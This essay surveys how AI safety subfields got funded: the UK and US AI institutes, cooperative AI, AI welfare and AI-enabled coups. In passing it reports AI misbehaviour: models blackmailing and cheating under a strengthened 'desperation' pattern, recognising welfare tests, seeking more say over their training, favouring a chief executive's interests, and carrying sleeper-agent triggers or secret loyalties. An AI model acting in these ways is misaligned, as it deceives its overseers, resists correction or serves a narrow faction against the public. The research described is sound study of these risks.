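In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. That June the Trump administration, which had already repealed Biden's executive order on AI, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, attributes the instruction to Trump's belief that AI has a branding problem. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

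The British institute has kept more of its original purpose than its new name suggests. It is part of the science department and tests powerful models before release, does research and develops technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million for it, about two years of its budget. The same package includes £165 million for defence against biological threats, which shows a real move towards security, but the institute still works on the risk of losing control of AI.

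The AI Security Institute, which started as a taskforce for adopting AI, now advises the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on how AI could go wrong. Its directors wrote to him on 29 November 2026, and the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, including its warning that companies now use AI to build their next models and that nobody knows how far this will go, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants an international agreement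 on AI at the G20 in 2027.

CAISSI has had a much harder year. It hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, and Congress began asking why in August. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

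CAISSI still helps test new models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. The White House finished its framework for these tests in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what the companies had agreed to or whether a model had passed.

### Kingdon's policy windows

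The American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly act on some problems and ignore others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He disagreed with the usual account of the order of events, in which officials notice a problem, look for solutions and then choose the best.

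Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, accidents, statistics or complaints persuade people that something needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists spend years working on proposals, often before anyone in power wants them. The political stream consists of elections, public mood and the ambitions of whoever holds office. Occasionally an event brings the three together and opens a policy window. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then attach their proposals to the current problem. The window may close within months, so a proposal that still needs work is usually too late.

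His theory fits 2023 fairly well. ChatGPT and GPT-4 created the problem. Sunak wanted Britain to be a "science and technology superpower" by 2030, and hosting a summit suited that ambition. ARC Evals had shown that outsiders could test a model before release. Hogarth and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Sunak on the taskforce, could bring the proposal to Sunak.

Kingdon also expected only proposals that politicians could accept to survive. The call for a pause had famous signatories and a simple demand, but a pause would have required the government to confront the companies and give up growth it had just promised. Testing needed no new law, the companies had agreed to it, and it cost little compared with the roughly £900 million Britain was already putting into computing.

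### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

A sceptic would answer that the preparation hardly mattered. Governments already test cars and medicines, so officials would have thought of testing a powerful new technology once millions of people were using it. A historian can find an earlier paper or pilot behind almost any policy and call it a "ready proposal", so Kingdon's theory may explain every success afterwards without predicting any. The sceptic could add that CSET, the most expensive preparation, was an American think tank, while the first institute opened in London.

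The point about CSET is strong. Its former staff held relevant jobs in Washington, but nothing here shows that its $100 million led to either institute, and the much cheaper test by ARC Evals looks more important. The British announcements are evidence against the rest of the argument. If ChatGPT naturally led governments to test for dangers, the April money should have been for testing, but officials planned to spend it on infrastructure and adoption. Safety research became a priority only after people with a different plan gained influence. The sceptic can reply that public alarm also grew during those eight weeks, partly because of the second letter. But researchers and company heads who had worried about extinction for years wrote and signed that letter, so it was also a product of preparation.

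What happened in other countries also suggests that publicity alone does not explain government interest in AI safety. ChatGPT became available in much of the world at once, but most governments did not set up an institute until they had seen Britain's. Canada's opened two years after ChatGPT's launch. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved from safety to investment and use, even though AI was more capable and better known than at the time of the Bletchley summit.

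Without prepared people, ChatGPT would probably still have led to large government spending on AI. Official testing would have come too, but likely later, and it would have concentrated on familiar failures such as inaccurate answers, with less attention to models that could attack networks or escape control. This is a judgement about a single year and a small group of people in London, and one different appointment might have changed the result.

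In a second case, from 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security breaches during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the resulting concern to the extra £120 million for Britain's institute. American officials faced the same incidents and also had a proposal ready. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously in June to establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and in November the centre was still receiving $10 million a year.

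## Cooperative AI and AI welfare, two fields seeded by a few donors

Cooperative AI studies how AI systems can reach mutually good outcomes with each other and with people. Less than five months after the paper that set out its problems, the field had a foundation with $15 million. It got this funding without a lawsuit, an alarming product or a prime minister who wanted to host a summit. Its first big donor, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, also gave early money to AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, for instance because they can suffer. AI welfare got its money later and in smaller amounts, and for a while the largest AI safety funder would not fund it.

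### How obedient agents can do badly together

An AI agent can do exactly what its owner wants and still help produce a result nobody wants. Suppose two companies each run an agent that draws on the same pool of computing power. If both agents hold back, each company gains 3. If only one grabs all it can, its owner gains 5 and the other company gets nothing. If both grab, they overload the pool and each company gains 1. Each agent does better for its owner by grabbing, whatever the other agent does, so two obedient agents leave their companies with 1 each instead of 3.

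Repeated dealings can fix this. Suppose each agent permanently stops cooperating with one that has grabbed, and counts a gain in the next round as worth a fraction *d* of the same gain now. Holding back for ever is worth at least as much as grabbing when:

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

This simplifies to *d* ≥ ½. Agents that care enough about the future can therefore hold back without losing out, but only if they recognise each other when they meet again. An agent that can return under a new name escapes the punishment, so the field includes work on identity and reputation as well as behaviour.

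Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Two pricing agents that learn to cooperate with each other have formed a cartel.

### From a paper to a foundation

In December 2020 Allan Dafoe of Oxford University and seven colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". They sorted the problems into four groups: understanding what others want, communicating with them, making promises they can believe, and building institutions such as norms and markets. Game theorists had studied these questions for decades, so the paper mostly gave existing work a common name and a list of next steps.

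A commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation on 4 May 2021. The foundation says the Center on Emerging Risk Research committed $15 million to it. The proposed trustees listed on an archived foundation page included Dafoe, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Dario Amodei, who had recently co-founded Anthropic. Ruairi Donnelly represented the donor.

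Donnelly had started the Center on Emerging Risk Research in 2019 with Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later Macroscopic Ventures. In July 2022 it had assets of around $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. Its 2021 statement about the grant mentioned only the quality of life of future generations, but some of its founders came from a group of effective altruists who worried most about s-risks, futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. Althaus had co-written a 2016 essay that called preventing them a neglected priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group from the same circle, still runs a fund to reduce s-risks, "particularly from advanced AI".

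Conflict between AI systems could cause such suffering. One system could try to coerce another by threatening to do what the other most wants to prevent. If the second system cares about people, the obvious threat is to hurt them, and the first may carry it out if the second refuses. By early 2020 Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had written a long research agenda on conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems. So the donor had its own reasons to care about the subject before Dafoe's paper came out.

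### What $15 million at the start changed

Dafoe and his colleagues did not have to spend years trying to persuade funders, as people who feared losing control of AI had, because their funder already agreed with them. A single commitment took the field past the $10 million marker on the day the public first heard of the foundation, which could start by making grants instead of raising money.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The foundation's *Announcements* describe the laboratory's goal as game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. In September 2021, the foundation's donor gave the laboratory another $3 million directly. With that much money promised, Conitzer could advertise for postdoctoral researchers and encourage doctoral students to apply. Both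 groups need to know that a laboratory will still exist in a few years.

The foundation came only five months after the paper, which probably makes the paper look more influential than it was. Donors seldom commit $15 million that quickly, so talks may well have started before publication. The paper had more effect on the next step, because a professor like Conitzer could learn from it what kind of project the foundation might support.

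Because cooperative AI was funded so quickly, it also avoided the scrutiny that slower fields faced. Open Philanthropy interviewed 25 AI researchers before it made the risk of losing control of AI a priority, and a second funder would have wanted its own reasons for backing cooperative AI. Instead, a single donor with unusual moral priorities decided that the subject deserved a field. Although the $15 million is good evidence of that donor's conviction, it is weak evidence that anyone else shared it.

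Stronger evidence came five years later, when the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a joint fund of up to $10 million on 11 June. ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm also contributed. Applicants had until 9 August to request up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for larger projects. The partners have not said how much each is paying.

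The call concerns large numbers of AI agents with different owners. It covers realistic simulated markets for testing them, ways to detect dangerous behaviour that appears only in groups, attacks on identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents already in use. These were mostly thought experiments in 2020, but by 2026 companies were deploying agents widely, and the partners could support the research without fearing astronomical suffering.

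### From philosophy to a job at Anthropic

Philosophers wrote about the moral status of machines long before anyone funded research on it. Hilary Putnam discussed the civil rights of robots in 1964. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of "mind crime", in which a powerful AI system creates vast numbers of conscious minds inside its simulations and then mistreats or deletes them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that an AI system with the same psychology as a human would deserve the same moral consideration. In 2021 Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering.

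None of this attracted much money. The Sentience Institute, which now studies artificial minds, started in 2017 with a focus on animals, and its founders doubted that they could raise much for artificial sentience. In 2022 Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine, who had publicly claimed that its chatbot was sentient. The story was in the news for weeks, but no funding programme followed.

New York University (NYU) opened a programme on the minds of animals and AI systems that autumn. In May 2024 the programme received a $6 million endowment, with $5 million from the Navigation Fund, an American foundation, and $1 million from Polaris Ventures, since renamed Macroscopic.

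In 2024, Good Ventures declined to fund research on digital minds, a term for AI systems that might be conscious or matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject, but they could only recommend grants, not make Good Ventures fund them. Moskovitz feared that such work would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humans, as in the *Terminator* films. Critics of Bostrom's book had made that mistake in 2015. A staff member at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies neglected causes, estimated that the organisation had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience because of the decision. By the end of 2025, Good Ventures was open to the subject again.

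Later in 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight colleagues published the report "Taking AI Welfare Seriously". Long runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, and Sebo directs the NYU programme. The report starts from the premise that a being deserves moral consideration if it is conscious, or perhaps if it can set and pursue its own goals in a sufficiently rich way. It then argues that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon meet one of these conditions, though it does not claim that any existing system is conscious. Because each step is uncertain, the report concludes only that companies should acknowledge the issue, start assessing their models and prepare policies.

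Researchers can assess whether a model might be conscious by turning scientific theories of consciousness into a checklist. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious when a central process makes selected information available to all its other parts. Researchers can look for such a process in a model's design without asking the model how it feels. Patrick Butlin and his colleagues published a method of this kind in 2023 and updated it in 2025. A model that meets many of the conditions is a better candidate for consciousness, but only if at least one of the theories is right.

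Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the report, joined Anthropic in autumn 2024 as its first researcher on AI welfare. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, written by people in the field, lists the hire among the events of 2025, perhaps because Fish's work became widely known that year. Because Fish was involved in both, and Anthropic had also supported the report, it is hard to treat the landmark text and the hire as separate causes. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours also took up AI welfare in 2024, when they knew of perhaps a few dozen people working on the subject's most important questions.

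### Welfare assessments at Anthropic

Anthropic expanded this work in 2025. It let Eleos, an outside organization, assess a model, gave some Claude models the ability to end distressing conversations, and discussed welfare in the documents it publishes with new models. Twenty-two of the 123 pages in its Claude 4 document dealt with whether the model might matter morally.

For Claude Mythos, Anthropic also brought in a clinical psychiatrist. Anthropic judged the model the "most psychologically settled" it had trained, according to the June 2026 issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic might have trained its models to give reassuring answers. When Anthropic measured emotion-like activity inside a later model, the readings shifted markedly towards happier emotions once the model had identified the welfare team as the questioner. A good score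 may therefore show that a model can recognise the test, much as with the safety benchmarks. The model's responses included a request that Anthropic check its reports about its feelings against evidence of its internal states.

Interpretability offers a way to do that. Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and influence what the model does. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated on tasks and resorted to blackmail more often. Strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. The result does not establish that Claude feels anything, but it gives skeptical engineers a practical reason to pay attention to these states.

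### Longview's two calls

Longview's 2025 request for proposals, issued with Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund, was the first large funding call for this subject alone. The funders identified the small number of people in the field as the main obstacle. They offered research fellowships, money for people changing careers, and grants for projects on topics such as law and public communication. Applications closed on 9 July 2025.

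The champion at Longview was Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist who manages its fund for the subject. Announcing the second round in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026), he wrote that most researchers were asking only whether an AI system was conscious, and were neglecting what it would mean for one to experience something as good or bad. He also wanted more work on trade between AI agents, which links AI welfare to cooperative AI, and on how society should respond to AI systems that seem to have moral status.

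Longview's 2026 call listed typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million, but applicants could request more or less. Research fellows could receive $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years. The call closed on 24 July 2026.

Some people who agree that digital minds matter still criticize Freitas-Groff's approach. In the comments on a Longview Philanthropy fundraising post, one person feared that general field-building would recruit people to study whether today's chatbots are conscious. This commenter cared far more about the very long run, when self-copying spacecraft might fill the universe with artificial minds. Freitas-Groff replied that the long-term future was his goal too, and that broad research was one of the best ways to influence it. Another commenter argued that society would settle the question politically, so the field first needed a reputation for careful research.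 The commenters disagree about whether studying present systems will help with distant ones, and neither side has much evidence.

### Has AI welfare passed $10 million?

No public record gives the total funding for AI welfare, though there is a prediction market on the field's funding. Longview's Digital Minds Fund, apparently the new name of its Digital Sentience Fund, is private and sends its reports only to donors, so outsiders can't add up Longview's grants.

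| Date | Field | Purpose | Amount | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Cooperative AI | Cooperative AI Foundation | $15M | Macroscopic |
| September 2021 | Cooperative AI | Carnegie Mellon laboratory | $3M | Macroscopic |
| May 2024 | AI welfare | NYU endowment | $6M | Navigation Fund, Macroscopic |
| July 2025 | AI welfare | Longview's first call | Undisclosed | Longview, Macroscopic, Navigation Fund |
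| June 2026 | Cooperative AI | Research on interacting agents | Up to $10M | Schmidt Sciences, Google, ARIA |
| July 2026 | AI welfare | Longview's second call | Undisclosed | Longview |

Longview's calls are dated by their deadlines. Cooperative AI had $18 million in commitments by late 2021 and may have $28 million with the new fund. The table lists only $6 million for AI welfare, some of which will pay for work on animals. According to a copy of a Longview page on the grants website Granted AI, after the 2025 call Longview still had about $2.5 million in proposals that it had checked and wanted to fund but could not. That suggests the round was worth millions of dollars rather than tens of millions.

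The number of people in the field gives a rough estimate of its spending. Freitas-Groff thought in 2025 that a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time. If 40 people cost $125,000 each per year, the field spends $10 million in two years, so total spending has very likely passed that amount by now. Grants alone have probably passed it too, but this is less certain because Anthropic or a university pays some of those people.

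The Astera Institute, a research foundation, plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour. This much larger sum should not count towards the total because it funds neuroscience, though the research may eventually help someone judge whether an AI system is conscious.

AI welfare meets the other conditions for a funded field: it has several organisations, paid posts and a funding call that has now run twice. Lack of people may limit it more than lack of money. In a debate among effective altruists about making AI welfare a priority, one participant who considered the issue important warned that the field could not use $50 million a year well, and that trying could make things worse.

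### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, became the best-known opponent of AI welfare work in August 2025. In an essay titled "We must build AI for people; not to be a person", he warned about systems that seem conscious and lead people to campaign for their rights. He wrote that there was "zero evidence" that existing AI was conscious, and asked developers not to create the illusion that it was.

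Long replied that the research Suleyman cited also found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Both men could be right, because a lack of evidence that today's models are conscious does not rule out that next year's will be. In a survey run by some of the newsletter's authors, most experts gave at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI already existed in 2025 and at least a 50% chance that it would by 2050. Those figures may be too high, because people who find the idea absurd are less likely to become experts in it.

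Suleyman and the funders agree on more than their exchange suggests. Longview also warns that people may wrongly attribute feelings to machines and suffer economic or psychological harm as a result, and it favours careful research over advocacy. They disagree mainly about whether studying machine feelings makes people more likely to make this mistake. A company that publishes a psychiatric assessment of its model may convince some readers that the model has feelings, however many caveats it adds.

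Too much sympathy for AI models could also block steps to reduce risks, as Longview warned in its 2026 call. People might hesitate to shut down or retrain a system that they believed could suffer, even if it felt nothing. A model that acts as though it has interests might resist being shut down. Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely than its predecessor to ask for a greater say in its own training and use.

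The research on emotion-like patterns, by contrast, suggests that ignoring a model's apparent distress also has risks, because desperation may make the model more likely to blackmail people. Neither finding shows whether attention to a model's welfare makes it harder to control. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, telling only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how they respond to correction and shutdown.

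Suleyman's objection has not stopped the grants, but AI welfare has other opponents. Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington state have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical that AI systems do not undergo experiences or feel joy or pain. Chris Olah of Anthropic, speaking at the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican, was less sure. Longview's second call invited religious scholars into the field, which makes sense if religious leaders will help decide what the public believes.

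### If the main donor left

Cooperative AI would probably survive the loss of Macroscopic. A charity, a technology company and a government agency now support the same research for their own reasons, and the spread of AI agents gives companies a commercial interest in how those agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation is less secure, because its partners have joined only one funding call and have not promised to cover its running costs. Without Macroscopic, the field might also drop the donor's original worry about threats and extreme suffering, since solving that problem would do little for a company running an online marketplace.

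AI welfare has no single main donor whose grants are public, but it has fewer independent funders than it seems to. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* page, the Navigation Fund has handed its part of this work to Astera. Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, funds both, so they count as one source. *A Year In Review, PRISM in 2025*, by Chadwick, Alexander and Millership, reports that the nonprofit PRISM, which runs events and a podcast about artificial consciousness, got its first money from the company Conscium. Good Ventures could replace a departing donor, but it has already changed its mind twice. No government appears among the funders.

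If Longview's donors lost interest, the field would probably shrink to a few academics and anyone Anthropic still employed to work on it. The NYU centre would last longest, because its $6 million endowment can pay out about $240,000 a year at a cautious 4%, enough for one or two researchers. Eleos and the new fellows depend on grants that somebody has to renew.

Funding from Macroscopic and Anthropic could also fall at the same time. Macroscopic Ventures plans to spend up to $100 million a year on grants and investments combined, so the $100 million in Manifund's table overstates its likely giving. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Anthropic's first two major funding rounds among its investments. If Macroscopic kept those shares, Anthropic's success has made it much richer, but a collapse in Anthropic's value would reduce Macroscopic's grants just when Anthropic had the least money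 for a welfare team. In that case, cooperative AI could turn to ARIA, while AI welfare would have to rely largely on McCaleb and Good Ventures.

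## AI-enabled seizures of power, where reports and career advice came before large grants

People who worry about AI-enabled coups fear that a president, a general or a company head could seize power using AI that obeys them perfectly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* made the case for this concern in April 2025, and 80,000 Hours published a career profile on the subject the same month. Longview's first call for proposals in the area closed in July 2026, but in December the concern was still somewhere between fringe and funded.

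Forethought is a nonprofit with offices in Oxford that studies how to prepare for AI far more capable than people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote its report.

### How AI could help a coup

Coups can succeed with very few soldiers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the examples of Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out a coup in 1981. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this using an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight each other, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Suppose a tenth of an army seizes the radio station and the main government buildings, then announces that the generals support a new leader. The other soldiers may all dislike this leader, but asking around is dangerous,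 so each takes the others' silence for support.

Someone who seizes power still needs other people's cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with it. An elected leader who removes checks and balances one by one, as happened in Venezuela, needs officials and judges to go along. Forethought argues that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary.

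A leader could replace human soldiers with AI systems that put the leader's orders first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. This can happen even if nobody involved in the purchase is planning a coup. Davidson thinks most American soldiers would refuse to help a president seize power because they are loyal to the Constitution, but programming military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief might be legal.

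*Loyalty Capture* (2026) placed eight frontier models in a company's reporting structure and found that their recommendations favoured the chief executive's personal interests, although nobody had told them to do this. The result is evidence against the hope that AI staff will be impartial by default, though giving biased business advice is very different from helping with a coup.

A chief executive might also order a company's AI engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including ones that armies eventually use. Davidson thinks a tenth of military systems would be enough if the rest did nothing in a crisis. The idea has some experimental support, since Anthropic has trained "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers that survived standard safety training. But 80,000 Hours notes that the hidden objectives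 tested so far are basic and easy to detect. Auditors might find a more sophisticated one in the training data if the company gave them access to it.

Forethought's third worry is that a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one AI project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each would work about five times as many hours as a human, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which may not happen. Even a tiny fraction of that workforce could design weapons, look for weaknesses in a constitution, hack an army's robots, or plant secret loyalties that nobody else had the tools to detect.

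Forethought wants AI companies to forbid their models from helping with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and protect them from tampering, even by senior executives. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure no one person commands enough of it to seize power. A determined leader could scrap some of these rules, but Forethought argues that most powerful people have good reason to support them now, because one of their rivals may eventually attempt a coup.

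Each step in the argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of how likely any of them is. A commenter on Forethought's Manifund page made this complaint and asked how anyone could test whether the safeguards work. Nobody can test most of them yet, but researchers can test audits by planting a loyalty in a model and seeing whether other researchers find it, much as Anthropic did with a hidden goal in its 2025 audit game.

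### Losing influence without a coup

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues published "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper about how people could lose their influence without anyone seizing it. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. A series of decisions that each might have seemed sensible at the time could lead to AI doing most of the work and AI companies paying most of the tax. A government could then hold honest elections and still have much less reason to care what voters wanted.

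The two concerns overlap. As 80,000 Hours defines them, gradual disempowerment could end with AI systems holding all the power, whereas extreme power concentration always leaves some people in charge, and they may have taken power suddenly. The difference affects which measures would help. For example, auditing military robots for secret loyalties would not help citizens whose government no longer needed their taxes. In the forum post *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar observes that people often work on measures against only one of these dangers without knowing which matters most. She suggests making public who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, because this might help against several of them.

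### How 80,000 Hours changed its list

80,000 Hours lists the problems where it thinks one more person can do the most good. Its profiles assess how large and neglected a problem is and how easily people could make progress on it. A concern can therefore rank highly partly because almost nobody is funding work on it.

80,000 Hours' top-ranked profile, on AI, had mainly been about systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* describes how the organisation broadened this focus in 2025. The organisation added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and put more speculative subjects, including digital minds and gradual disempowerment, in a group of emerging priorities. It also removed effective altruism from the list, because ways of solving problems were hard to rank against the problems themselves.

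80,000 Hours had previously listed "risks of stable totalitarianism" as an emerging challenge. It thought this topic overlapped with AI-enabled seizures of power, but wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most severe and urgent. It also wanted to include cases where a small group gains dangerous amounts of control without creating a totalitarian state.

The new profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, was short and, according to a footnote, "largely based" on Forethought's report. Hadshar later wrote a much longer replacement, "Extreme power concentration". 80,000 Hours' archive dates it to October 2025, but the audio edition of Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) gives December. Besides power grabs, the replacement covers two other ways power could become extremely concentrated. Some people could become rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and the public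 could lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it.

Forethought reports on its fundraising page, *Donate*, that 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration second on its list of problems and called Forethought's research one of the main influences on the new ranking. Forethought has an obvious reason to advertise its influence when asking for donations, but the footnote and Hadshar's authorship make the claim easy to believe.

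### What the new label added

The term "stable totalitarianism" describes a possible end state, a regime that lasts indefinitely, but it doesn't identify a problem a computer scientist could work on. "AI-enabled power grabs" draws attention to particular people, the systems they would need and the moments when someone could stop them. A researcher can try to detect a secret loyalty in a model, and a lawyer can draft a contract that limits what a government may do with a company's models.

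The ranking of gradual disempowerment suggests that this practicality helped. Kulveit and colleagues published on this closely related danger three months before Forethought published its work, yet their subject was placed in the lower group. They described a process with no obvious culprit, which is harder to turn into a list of safeguards. But Forethought also had closer ties to 80,000 Hours, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the label.

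The later change from "power grabs" to "power concentration" was also meant to make the language less adversarial. Hadshar's profile calls the older phrase "spicier" and recommends the softer tone because work on this problem could easily backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas. If everyone suspects everyone else of planning to seize power, some may try to do it first. Stricter government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by officials more likely, even while making one by a chief executive less likely.

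Neither label created donors' interest in the subject. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had run the 2015 research competition, was offering grants on "AI-driven power concentration" in 2024, before Forethought's report or the new profile existed.

### Two calls for proposals

The Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million and chose 13 projects, according to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, so the average grant was at most about $308,000. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* received money to investigate how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military. The newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup planned to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, proposed a system that would pay data owners each time an AI system used their data. One project set out to map how AI could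 help governments concentrate power through mass surveillance, but much of the programme dealt with corporate influence that was already visible.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* is much closer to Forethought's argument. It warns about models with singular or secret loyalties and about leaders with exclusive access to the best AI. Its 12 priority areas include "law-following AI", systems that would refuse illegal orders. This is difficult because an order may look lawful to the model even though a court would later reject it. Other areas include the chain of command for autonomous weapons and monitoring of private agreements between governments and AI companies. Longview asked applicants to focus on extreme concentration of power rather than existing inequalities, and it ruled out partisan proposals.

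Longview planned typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible. Individuals could apply separately for about three months of support while they moved into the field. Longview hoped to hear from people including former military officers, law professors and investigative journalists. It did not state a total budget.

Forethought's report seems to have changed what kind of work funders wanted to support. Donors were already willing to fund work on AI and power in 2024, but by 2026 the largest call was for safeguards against the specific dangers Davidson and his colleagues had described. The report is the most likely source of Longview's wording, because Longview had evaluated and endorsed Forethought by the end of 2025. But several others had written about the subject by 2026, and the wording could have come from them.

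### Forethought's budget and Coefficient's absence

Forethought raised $5.2 million in about a year from private donors and institutions, and at the end of 2025 it sought another $3.9 million (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). Of this, $2.4 million would keep it running at its baseline budget from December 2026 to June 2027. The rest would pay for growth from about 13 full-time staff to 16 in 2026. Coups are only part of Forethought's work, which also includes the character of AI models, possible deals with AI systems and the governance of space.

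Coefficient Giving endorses Forethought and recommends it to other donors, but apparently does not fund it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who supported Forethought through Manifund, wrote in a comment there that Coefficient could not fund it directly, for reasons he did not think were particularly important. Coefficient also does not appear to have announced a programme on power concentration, although an employee has invited people with plans in the area to apply to an existing scheme for career changes. The field therefore has supporters inside the largest funder, but does not yet appear to have its own budget there.

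New organisations have been slow to appear. The groups that 80,000 Hours names as interested in the problem, such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Institute for Law & AI, all do other work too. Forethought tried to encourage founders with its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which offered people who responded by 1 February 2026 seed funding, introductions to donors and help setting up projects. Longview also wanted to hear from potential founders.

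AI companies have shown interest as well. Forethought advises staff at frontier laboratories and has advised companies on model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that important people there and at Anthropic think highly of Forethought. This interest commits the companies to very little, whereas Forethought asked for published rules, outside checks on whether models follow them, and security that would stop even a chief executive from tampering with a model.

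### Not yet a funded field

The concern does not yet fully qualify as a funded field. It has paid positions and more than one funder, but no funder has run a second dedicated round, and publicly recorded funding totals less than $10 million.

| Marker | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First full-time post | Passed by 2025 |
| First grant above $1 million | Possibly passed, but no public example |
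| $10 million in total | Probably passed, but not documented |
| Second independent funder | Passed, if Longview has made awards |
| Recurring grants | Not yet |

If half of the $5.2 million Forethought raised went to work on coups (a guess), that and FLI's $4 million add up to $6.6 million. Longview would have to have awarded another $3.4 million for the total to reach $10 million. That is less than 2% of what Manifund expects Longview to give in 2026, and seven grants of $500,000 would cover it. The total therefore probably exceeds $10 million, though published awards alone can't prove it.

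In late 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations, and even fewer who did so full-time. A similar number of people worked on AI welfare that year, but Longview has already run two funding calls for it.

### Did the career listing cause any of this?

80,000 Hours based its first profile of the problem largely on Forethought's report, the main text on the subject. The profile came out the same month and put the concern on a prominent career list. Karnofsky, by contrast, had taken eight years to accept the argument about losing control of AI, which came from the same circle.

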